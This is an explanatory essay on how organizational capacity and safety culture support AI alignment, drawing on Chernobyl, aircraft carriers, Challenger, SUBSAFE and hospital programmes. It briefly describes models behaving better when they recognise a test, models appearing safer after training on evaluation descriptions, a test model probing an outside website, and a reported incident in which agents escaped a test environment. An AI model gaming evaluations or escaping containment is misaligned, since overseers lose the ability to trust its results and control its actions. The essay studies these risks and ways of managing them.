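# Organizational capacity and safety culture as investments in AI alignment

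## What do organizational capacity and safety culture mean for AI alignment?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, even when no one is checking. Technical researchers develop methods for training the systems, testing them, understanding what goes on inside them and monitoring what they do, but an organization has to put those methods into practice. Somebody at an AI company has to run the test, read the result correctly and tell a person with power over the schedule, and that person has to accept a delay if the result is bad. Companies would need this organizational competence only temporarily if researchers could solve alignment for good. But if companies must manage alignment for as long as they develop AI, their competence looks like part of alignment itself, and funders have reason to ask whether it deserves as much money and effort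 as research.

Organizational capacity is an organization's ability to notice danger, decide well and act in time. It depends on people, authority, procedures and resources. Safety culture consists of the shared habits and priorities that determine how people treat safety when it competes with speed or cost.

### Solving alignment or managing it

On the solution view, a good enough method could solve alignment once and for all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, holds a stark version of this view. It expects human extinction if companies build smarter-than-human AI too soon, and it wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Others who hold the solution view are hopeful. In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years.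 Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, explained in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023) that they planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher about as able as a human one, then use it to solve the rest. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that the problem increasingly looked solvable.

On the ongoing-management view, alignment is a continuing risk that people have to find, reduce and watch as systems change. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, contrasts this view with MIRI's. People disagree about what they want from AI, and their wishes change, partly because of AI itself, so developers have no fixed goal to meet. Even with a fixed goal, no general procedure can certify that a complex model will meet it in every situation, and a failure rate that looks tiny in testing yields many failures over millions of uses.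 Models that each behave well can also cause harm as a group. Großmann grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that worst-case proofs do not make every real system hard to check. The argument is therefore stronger against a general guarantee than against methods good enough to leave companies with little to manage.

The two views overlap. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines "solving" narrowly, leaving out permanent safety and safety with ever more capable AI, and grants that such a solution would not be enough on its own under strong competition. Anyone who expects that kind of solution still needs competent organizations afterwards. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher who in March 2025 called AI safety a never-ending institutional challenge, compares AI to nuclear technology, which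 reliably does what its users want, while the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. One commenter replied that far smarter AI would eliminate most of today's institutional problems, so the challenge would last a few decades at most. That is still long enough for many generations of models.

Casper prioritizes government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness, while Großmann wants money to go into the resilience of institutions and societies. Neither concludes that AI companies should improve their own management, so placing the needed competence inside the companies requires a further argument. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), made such an argument for nuclear power. It concentrated on plant operators because human performance and plant safety are most closely linked there. An AI developer is in a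 similar position, since its staff handle a new model before any outsider does.

### From training run to release

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. In a training run, the developer's computers adjust those numbers, often over weeks or months, until the model does well on examples and feedback. An evaluation is a structured test of what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software, or of what it tends to do, such as cheating on a task that it cannot finish. Evaluators also red-team the model, which means attacking or provoking it to find risks that nobody had listed. A release gives other people access to the model, usually through an online service that the company can change or switch off, but sometimes as a file that it cannot recall. Some of the danger comes before release, because staff may already be using the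 model internally.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as the most prominent. Campos and colleagues recommend writing such rules in if-then form. For example, if a model's score on a hacking test reaches a set level, then its safeguards must reach a matching level, such as stopping a set share of attempts at misuse. Both levels should follow from a risk tolerance, which is the maximum acceptable risk. The US aviation regulator's tolerance for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had stated its risk tolerance in comparable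 terms.

They also want developers to settle these levels before the final training run and leave only measurement and red-teaming for later. A company that waits until the model is finished has to decide what would stop a release when it has the most to lose by stopping. Companies can also rewrite their own rules. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some have recently revised their frameworks after crossing earlier risk thresholds, or when regulations took effect.

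### Four parts of organizational capacity

**Staffing** means having enough people with the right knowledge and enough time for them to use it. The IAEA's advisers asked for enough experienced staff to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure". At an AI company, staffing determines how many evaluators test a new model and how long they have, such as two people for four days or six for a month.

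**Stop authority** is the recognized right to halt a training run, test or release, and **escalation** is passing a warning to someone with the authority and knowledge to act on it. The two belong together because an engineer who sees at two in the morning that a model under test is probing a stranger's website needs to know both whom to wake and whether to cut the connection first. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) proposes that for each risk a team name an accountable owner, a trigger that reveals the problem and a person with authority to contain it. Agreement in advance matters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from disasters in other industries, contrasts organizations that have already agreed to treat a given concern as decisive with those that reargue it each time.

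**Decision procedures** turn evidence into a choice. Suppose a model scores just below the safety framework's limit, and the evaluators think it could score higher with more attempts. A good procedure specifies in advance who decides and whether "just below" counts as a pass. Campos and colleagues would give every risk a named owner, have the board oversee senior managers' decisions and let independent auditors challenge them. Procedures that start only when somebody files a formal change can miss many changes, because a supplier may update a model without notice, or an AI agent may accumulate stored information that alters its behaviour. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* therefore recommends using tools to detect changes as well as keeping records of them.

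**High-reliability practices** are the routines of organizations that run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Their staff pay attention to small irregularities, and their managers value maintenance as well as novelty. For example, if a monitoring tool loses a few minutes of records overnight, an AI team with these practices investigates in the morning even if nothing bad happened.

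A weakness in any of these can make the others ineffective, as when an engineer has the authority to stop a test but nobody has time to watch it. The Singapore Consensus attributes most safety-related failures to problems in how organizations identify and address risks, as well as to flaws in system design. It also finds that audits of organizational safety are uncommon in AI, so outsiders have little direct evidence of how well companies do on any of the four.

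### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Others began using the term before it had a clear meaning, and in 1991 the group defined it as the combination of traits and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The IAEA's 2016 definition, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is almost the same but no longer mentions nuclear plants.

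The group's definition gives managers and staff different roles. Managers set clear responsibilities, provide adequate resources, and avoid rewarding output at the expense of safety. Staff respond with a questioning attitude, careful work and open communication. Following good procedures mechanically does not satisfy the definition.

A 1992 IAEA review describes how the lack of such a culture contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. The operators had planned a test at a reactor power of 700 megawatts. When they could not reach that level, they went ahead at 200, changing the test on the spot without stopping to think. Staff at Ignalina, another Soviet plant, had discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods could add to the reaction they were supposed to shut down, but nobody corrected the fault. The Chernobyl operators also did not know the causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor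 in Leningrad. The advisory group concluded that the disaster "flowed from deficient safety culture" among designers and regulators as well as operators.

That same review moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. The Soviet remedies after the accident included extra neutron-absorbing material in the core, faster emergency shutdown, and a two-key system for bypassing the protection. Weak safety culture helps explain why a known fault stayed in place for years, but removing it required engineering changes. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in the foreword to a 2002 agency report that engineered safeguards were essential and that the workforce's commitment to safety was equally important. David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, has urged that AI companies be run like nuclear plants. A company that did this would need both engineered safeguards and a workforce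 committed to safety.

### Reason's four components, and the difference between culture and climate

The IAEA definition describes an ideal and leaves out how to reach it. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, made that complaint and broke the idea into four components:

- In a reporting culture, people report their own errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, managers encourage such reports and do not punish honest mistakes, but everyone knows that sabotage or reckless conduct will bring sanctions.
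- In a flexible culture, control passes to the experts on the spot during an emergency and returns to the usual hierarchy afterwards.
- In a learning culture, the organization draws the right conclusions from its information and carries out major reforms when they call for them.

Together these components produce what Reason calls an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know its current dangers. They also depend on one another. When nothing has gone badly wrong for a while, reports of small failures are among the few sources of warning, and staff will not file them if they expect punishment. For example, an engineer who left a test environment open to the internet is often the person best placed to report it.

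Reason's evidence comes from aviation. A US reporting scheme run by NASA protects pilots from penalties for inadvertent violations if they report within ten days and meet conditions that exclude crimes and accidents. It received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 30,000 in 1995, or over 2,500 a month. At British Airways, where managers promised not to discipline staff for reported incidents except in rare cases, filings more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Reports that the airline classed as severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. The rise in filings is good evidence that managers can change what people report. The fall in severe reports is weaker evidence that flying became safer, because it relies on one airline's own classifications and has no comparison group.

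Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and refers to what staff say about safety in their workplace at a given time. Mearns and Flin, in *Assessing the state of organizational safety* (1999), compare climate to a snapshot and describe culture as the more enduring set of values, assumptions and expectations. Researchers usually measure climate with questionnaires and study culture through observation and interviews (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2018).

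An organization's stated values can differ from the assumptions its members share. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024) draws on Edgar Schein, a scholar of organizations who distinguished visible signs and stated values from the shared assumptions beneath them. People seldom voice these assumptions because they take them for granted. Employees of an AI company might truthfully say in a survey that they feel free to raise concerns, while all of them assume that release dates never change.

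### When capacity becomes something to invest in

A funder can treat organizational capacity as an investment only if money or effort can increase it and someone can tell that it has increased.

Reason argued that managers could build a safety culture by assembling the right practices, because practices respond to changes in structure and routine, while an organization's values are hard to change on purpose. *Unsafe at any AUC* disputes that kind of confidence. It argues that safety cultures emerge from the way people in an organization deal with one another, so nobody can install their elements like components and expect a predictable reduction in risk. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A company can pay for more evaluators, a confidential reporting channel or regular drills, but it cannot assume that staff will trust the channel or that a given sum will prevent a given number of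 accidents.

It is harder to tell whether capacity has risen. The IAEA's advisers expected every organization to respond to their account of good practice with "But this is what we do already". They therefore looked for tangible signs, such as the backlog of pending work orders, how long safety systems stay out of service, and whether people follow procedures when there is a quicker way. The agency has since published a model of safety culture. Organizations can use it to set goals and measure progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. The National Academies are wary of survey numbers and think surveys are useful mainly for the conversations that follow. A company that paid managers for higher scores could easily get them without having those conversations.

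Technical research has to meet the same two conditions, and its results can also mislead. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that familiarity with the tests can make a model appear safer than it is.

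## How do high-reliability organizations work?

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started to study organizations that seemed bound to have disasters but rarely did. They picked three with good records: flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control, and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. As Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, the project began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from all three felt they faced the same challenges.

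The researchers relied on long observation because they did not yet know what to ask in a questionnaire. They followed the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains in all, from training off California to the South China Sea.

### What the Berkeley researchers saw

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes work on aircraft carriers, under conditions that should lead to failure. Sailors launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, refuel them with the engines running and work among live bombs. Many of the crew are about 20 years old. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the entire crew changes about every forty months.

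The researchers concluded that this turnover does some good. Because newcomers keep arriving, the crew never stops training, and all but the most junior people teach while they learn. Young officers question the routines, and chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, defend the ones that work. The manuals mostly record past mistakes. The crew knows how to run the whole deck mainly from practice, so it has to rebuild that knowledge after a long refit. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's training period, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

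Air traffic controllers achieve reliability under nearly opposite conditions. Few of them leave, their equipment changes little, and fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart, leave a wide safety margin. High reliability therefore does not depend on one way of staffing. According to Roberts, the organizations shared other practices, including continuous training, several channels for urgent information and cross-checks on critical decisions. An AI company, with new models every few months, resembles the carrier more than the control centre. The lost two weeks illustrate the risk it takes when it shortens preparation to save time or money.

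### Five principles and a fire that escaped

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who joined the Berkeley project, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to summarize what reliable organizations do in five principles. Three are about noticing trouble early, and two are about containing it. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick, 2007), which they wrote together, applies the principles to a failure. In May 2000, a crew near Los Alamos, New Mexico, started a planned burn of 300 acres to remove dead wood and grass that could feed a larger wildfire. The burn escaped and became the Cerro Grande fire, which destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage.

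Preoccupation with failure means treating a small lapse as a possible symptom of a larger problem. When a sailor on one carrier reported a lost tool, officers grounded all the aircraft and then commended the sailor, according to the Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of a 1999 paper by Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. Coutu's interview with Weick, *Sense and Reliability*, has a similar story about the rocket scientist Wernher von Braun. After a missile went out of control during testing, an engineer admitted to possibly short-circuiting it. The admission spared the team an expensive redesign, and von Braun sent the engineer a bottle of champagne. The crew at Cerro Grande responded weakly to early warnings. Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. On the first night the crew could not put out the inner edge of the strip it had burned as a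 boundary, so the leader let that edge burn and carried on.

Nuclear plant workers practise reluctance to simplify when they shut down an air supply system. They check the whole system for valves and pipes that somebody may have added since the blueprints were finished, rather than trust the blueprints. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from Finland's transport agency, Traficom, recounts that staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had neither experienced nor deduced every way the plant could fail. The Cerro Grande planners, by contrast, trusted a difficulty score. Mike Powell, who led the burn, rated its difficulty on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 that was on the internet by mistake. On the correct scale of 1, 3 and 5, the same judgments would have added up to a moderate-to-high difficulty. Powell was not qualified to lead a high-complexity burn, which would also have required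 more firefighters on standby.

Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to what the front line is doing now. As a jet approaches a carrier, as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening to the same radio traffic, and they react almost instantly to anything that departs from the routine. No one was following Powell's fire this closely. At three in the morning, with an exhausted crew and an unexpectedly active fire, Powell asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher could not approve the request until a supervisor arrived at seven. Dispatch then refused to release anyone until Powell declared the fire escaped, although Powell wanted the crew to stop it from escaping. The two sides also argued about who would pay. The new crew arrived at eleven, and by one in the afternoon the fire was out of bounds.

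Commitment to resilience means keeping enough spare capacity and skill to recover from errors after they happen. Units on aircraft carriers normally work below full capacity so that one can take over another's tasks, and officers learn several other jobs. At the Cerro Grande fire, the remaining firefighters had worked for nearly thirty hours when relief came, past their normal limit of sixteen.

Deference to expertise means that the person who knows most about a problem decides what to do about it, regardless of rank. The dispatcher instead deferred to an absent supervisor while the person who could see the fire was on the telephone. Deference can also go too far. Paul Gleason, a celebrated firefighter, took over from Powell on Friday morning, and Weick raises the remote possibility that others then watched the fire less carefully because they assumed Gleason would see everything.

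Weick picked out these warnings after learning how the fire ended. The case illustrates the principles, but it cannot show how many fires with similar warnings caused no damage. Hospitals have since built programmes on the principles, and these programmes are a more direct test.

*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers which practices of high-reliability organizations AI companies could use. Tracking failures and resisting oversimplification seem to transfer easily. Deference to expertise is harder, because the people best at designing AI systems may not be the best at judging how they could go wrong. The post's main doubt is that aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers repeat similar tasks and soon discover their mistakes, whereas AI researchers do not, so the designers of new aircraft may be a better comparison. This doubt applies more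 to a decision to train a much more capable model than to running AI agents day to day, where staff can see thousands of outcomes.

### Who decides in an emergency

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a serious problem, without asking permission. Danger develops too quickly there for anyone to consult a chain of command. Superiors may review the decision afterwards and criticize it, but they do not punish the sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate a sailor who was right. The Berkeley researchers had expected the crew to run flight operations by formal orders.

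The sailor gains authority over a single decision but keeps the same rank. Roberts describes this shift of control, which Reason called a flexible culture, across the organizations in the original study, and says it happens at the busiest times as well as in emergencies. Managers leave operational decisions to people near the work, monitor them, and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong.

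Rank also helps the informal system work. The crew plans the next day's flights through a long negotiation among units, by telephone and in person. Officers resist demands that would endanger their units and ask other units for what they need. A senior officer settles the matter by direct order only if they deadlock, which is rare. Rochlin and colleagues rarely saw officers hoard information or undermine one another, because everyone's rank is stable and promotion follows known rules. An AI company that abolished hierarchy would lose this advantage. It could instead let any evaluator pause a test and have a named manager decide whether to resume it.

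### Backups and shared causes

Reliable organizations also use redundancy, which means having a second person or device ready to catch what the first one misses. One example is the carrier's arresting gear, the cables stretched across the deck to catch each landing jet. Crews set four engines below deck to match the jet's weight and speed. If they set an engine for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear off the jet's tailhook, and if they set it for too light an aircraft, the jet can roll off the deck into the sea. By April 1987 the Enterprise had recovered aircraft 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, and its records contained no setting error that had caused the loss of an aircraft.

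Redundancy is attractive because one check can catch a fault that another misses. Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of faults, and that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely. Together, the checks will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of faults, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a shared cause defeats all three checks. They miss that 5%, plus 0.1% of the remaining 95%:

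0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

The total is about 5.1%, or 51 faults in a thousand. A fourth check of the same quality would reduce it only to about 5.0%, while halving the shared cause would reduce it to about 2.6%. Once an organization has a few decent checks, it gains far more by making them independent than by adding more.

The Navy keeps the arresting gear's four engines in separate compartments, and separate teams set them by hand, so a mistake can affect all four only if it comes from the control tower, where the crew has further cross-checks. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had backup generators, but in 2011 a single tsunami flooded most of them. The IAEA's investigation concluded that the culture of Japan's nuclear regulator had contributed to the disaster. In a review of the regulator, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson listed inadequate staffing, too little technical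 competence and complacency based on redundancy among its weaknesses.

If an AI model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, three safety evaluations of it can all be misleading for the same reason. The company would then learn more by monitoring how people use the model than by running a fourth evaluation of the same kind.

### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow took a much gloomier view of hazardous technology in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, meaning that they follow from the system's design even if nobody is negligent. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving people little time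 or slack to intervene.

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators faced confusing, partly contradictory instruments. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling it needed. Perrow also thought no organization could manage such systems well. Tight coupling requires central control, because a local improvisation can spread trouble, but interactive complexity requires local discretion, because only people close to the problem can make sense of it. Extra safety devices help less than they seem to, since each one adds complexity.

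The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls in the archives, although no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, a record that seemed to show high reliability. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, raised a sabotage alarm after seeing a figure, later found to be a bear, climbing the fence. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland. Its crew had been watching the base's missile-warning radar, as a backup in case a Soviet attack destroyed it. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded,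 commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack. Sagan also found that military organizations protected their reputations in ways that kept them from learning from such incidents.

The Berkeley group replied directly to Perrow that organizations were already doing what theory held to be impossible. *The Field Guide's Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarizes the 1991 paper in which La Porte and Paula Consolini set out this puzzle. A carrier crew combines central control with local discretion by keeping ranks fixed while letting authority shift from person to person. Weick and Sutcliffe added that attentive people can change the two properties that worried Perrow, because they understand more of a complex system and notice a chain of events early, which gives them time to interrupt it.

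The two positions are closer than they sound, because a very low accident rate is still above zero. Experienced carrier crew told Rochlin and colleagues that the whole fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious errors with arresting gear in twenty years, which the researchers converted to about one per million settings. A typical deployment involves 30,000 to 40,000 settings, so the Navy should expect one such error every 25 to 33 deployments. The Navy can tolerate that rate because it loses one aircraft at a time, but the same rate would be unacceptable if a single error could harm millions of people.

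*High reliability organizations (2019)* asks whether any arrangement consistently reduces accidents in dangerous work or whether the ideal is an illusion. The Berkeley research cannot answer this question. Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field first choose organizations they believe are reliable and then look for the reasons, so they cannot tell whether less reliable organizations follow the same practices. The original team also studied only parts of larger organizations. PG&E, which ran the admired Diablo Canyon plant, later had a deadly gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, which Roberts counts as a failure of reliability. An AI company could likewise have an excellent evaluation team and still make dangerous decisions elsewhere.

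In a 2009 article, Leveson and three co-authors argued that Perrow's school was too pessimistic, that the high-reliability school was too optimistic, and that both confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because its software registered a brief sensor signal, produced when the craft's legs unfolded, as a landing and shut off the engines high above the ground. Each part worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how the parts would interact. Leveson recommends identifying the conditions that would make the whole system dangerous, then building controls against them into its technology, management and regulation. The criticism matters for AI because evaluators can run every required test correctly and still miss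 the danger if nobody chose the right tests.

This debate affects where an AI company should spend its money. If Perrow is right, the company should loosen the coupling in its systems, for example by giving AI agents fewer permissions, adding delays before irreversible actions, or releasing a model only through a service that the company can switch off. If the Berkeley group is right, the company can gain a lot of safety by training front-line staff and giving them authority. Leveson's view favours designing these technical and organizational measures together. The carrier evidence fits that advice best, since carriers rely on both an attentive crew and four physically separate engines.

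### How NASA came to accept a known fault

Organizations can also lose their reliability gradually while following their own rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People come to accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has followed from them yet. Vaughan developed the idea in a 1996 study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

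Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for hot gas to damage them, but engineers found such damage after early flights. They investigated, judged that the seals could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly again. Its safe return looked like evidence that they were right. They could then compare new damage with the level they had already accepted rather than with the original design, and so a departure from the design became an ordinary part of flying.

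A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Twenty-four shuttle missions returned safely before Challenger's last flight. Even if each had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would have been about 38%.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued for a delay. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings sealing the booster joints would fail. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. Earlier, people who wanted to fly had to show that the launch was safe, but by then people who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. The engineers could not prove their case, and managers went ahead. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold stiffened both. Redundancy gives less protection than it appears to when a single cause can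 affect both the main part and its backup.

Vaughan rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives. They were experienced, followed the procedures and sincerely believed that the launch was safe. The case suggests that attention to small failures is not enough, because NASA's engineers recorded the damage openly and studied it for years, but each study ended with another reason to keep flying. Replacing the managers would not have changed that, but a rule might have, if it had stopped flights whenever damage exceeded what the design allowed and until engineers fixed the joint.

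### Normalization of deviance in AI development

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift. They describe four mechanisms and illustrate them with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. In one mechanism, structural secrecy, the division of labour and the reporting lines are enough to keep information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides anything.

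| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | Counterpart in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Before Challenger, a slipping schedule put the burden of proof on those who urged delay | Rivalry between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | A model passes its tests and causes no disaster, which makes stricter standards harder to demand for the next one |
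| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators handled odd readings informally, so people with authority did not learn of them | Safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator nominally oversaw | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks |

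Barkett and colleagues think that AI companies face all four at once, that their systems are harder to understand than a rocket joint, and that they lack the decades of experience that NASA and Boeing had. They also point to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. They conclude that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those processes. They think each new model should need its own positive evidence of safety, whatever happened with earlier models.

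The study's explanation of how drift could happen is stronger than its evidence that drift is happening. Its three cases are among the most thoroughly investigated failures of the past half-century, which makes the mechanisms easy to trace. But all three ended in disaster, and the study does not compare them with organizations that avoided disaster under similar pressures. The carriers would be a useful comparison because they faced production pressure too. Rochlin and colleagues described the Navy as a "can-do" organization whose people hate to admit that a ship is not ready. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cannot show how often these mechanisms lead to failure. They cite a 2023 review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in aviation, healthcare, nuclear power, rail, and oil and gas. This suggests that the process is common, in which case it must often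 stop short of catastrophe.

The evidence about AI companies is indirect, consisting largely of public resignations, revised safety frameworks and gaps between test results and behaviour in use. Barkett and colleagues admit that the same evidence would appear if companies were learning under difficult conditions. AI also differs from the earlier cases. An engineer can measure damage to an O-ring, but AI developers often cannot tell a worrying anomaly from normal behaviour. They also discuss the risks of their own technology far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does little if the structure stays the same, but concede that this claim is hard to verify.

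One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to collect every revision of the companies' safety frameworks, record whether each one tightened or loosened the rules, and compare the dates with safety findings and competitors' moves. A company is probably drifting if it relaxes a limit just after a rival's release, with no new evidence about risk. It is more likely to be learning if it changes its limits after a surprising test result and explains how the result justifies the change. The revisions are already public, so researchers could begin without the companies' cooperation.

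## Do safety-culture programmes reduce accidents, and would they at AI companies?

Studies of aircraft carriers and shuttle launches describe how organizations stay safe or fail, but they cannot show whether changing an organization's practices reduces accidents. The best evidence on that comes from the US Navy's submarine force and from hospitals, which tried to improve safety and measured the results. Their largest improvements involved dangers that engineers or doctors already understood, which limits what an AI company can expect from copying them.

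### Submarines before and after 1963

In April 1963 the USS Thresher, then the Navy's most advanced submarine, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to Congress, describes the Navy's best guess at the cause: a pipe joint in the engine room failed, salt spray shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air system that should have lifted the submarine to the surface. At the Thresher's last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 such joints with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. They found 14% below standard, which suggests more than 400 weak joints in all. The Navy did not learn the exact cause of the sinking. *H-019-3* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history of submarine accidents, notes that some acoustic experts doubt the flooding account because recordings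 of the sinking lack the noise of a leak.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and to get them back to the surface if they flood. Each year staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Inspectors certify the design, materials, construction and testing of every part this aim depends on, and they accept no work without signed records. A programme manager manages each submarine's cost and schedule, but a separate engineering authority sets the standards and decides on any exception, and a third office audits the work.

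Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the sixty years after the Thresher sank, the Navy lost only one more, the USS Scorpion in 1968, according to NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023).

Accounts differ on whether SUBSAFE covered the submarine Scorpion. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats it as covered and links its loss to an overhaul that the Navy had cut short. The Navy says it had never certified the Scorpion, and Sullivan testified that the programme would probably not have prevented the loss. The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013) explains that the Scorpion was older than the programme and lacked its design changes. So five years after SUBSAFE began, some crews were still going to sea without its full protection.

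Accidents had also become less frequent before SUBSAFE. Cox lists nine commissioned submarines that sank in accidents from 1915 to 1941, or one every three years. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of the Thresher, the list has three, including the Thresher, or about one every six years. Cox warns that these totals depend on what counts as a loss. At the later rate, the Navy would have lost ten more submarines in the following sixty years, but it lost only one, which is still a striking improvement.

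SUBSAFE probably deserves only part of the credit. One of the three postwar sinkings followed a battery explosion and another followed a collision, and SUBSAFE is not designed to prevent either. The Navy also replaced its diesel boats with nuclear ones over the same decades, and three sinkings are too few to estimate the earlier rate precisely. More direct evidence comes from 2005, when the USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died and the bow was badly damaged, but the submarine surfaced and got home. Officials told The Day that SUBSAFE was critical to its return, although they had an interest in praising their own programme.

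### Hospital programmes

Genesis Health System, a US hospital group, built a safety programme on high-reliability principles, with safety rounds, short team meetings, coaches, and recognition for staff who caught errors. In *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system*, Cropper, Harb and colleagues (2018) reported a steady fall over nine years in serious safety events, which are departures from the standard of care that reach a patient and cause more than minor, temporary harm.

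In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, Raemon noted that these events had fallen to zero and found the figure hard to believe. It calls for caution because Genesis's own staff decided which events were serious, and the study had no comparison hospitals. Four of the five researchers worked for Genesis. Doctors had no formal training in reporting events and mostly relied on nurses to do it, so some harm may not have been counted. Raemon still found it encouraging that an industry might have become safer on purpose.

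Larger studies have found smaller effects. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies and concluded that high-reliability programmes are associated with better patient safety. In one of the studies, 32 children's hospitals reduced serious safety events by 32% in three years, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 days of patient care. That study also lacked a comparison group. Morales and colleagues did not grade the studies' quality.

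Of the eleven studies, the one with the strongest design compared 18 facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which had started a high-reliability programme, with 121 others. Staff at the 18 facilities gave better ratings for teamwork, openness about errors and fair treatment of people who made them, and they reported more safety events. But the two groups did not differ significantly in serious safety events. These are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

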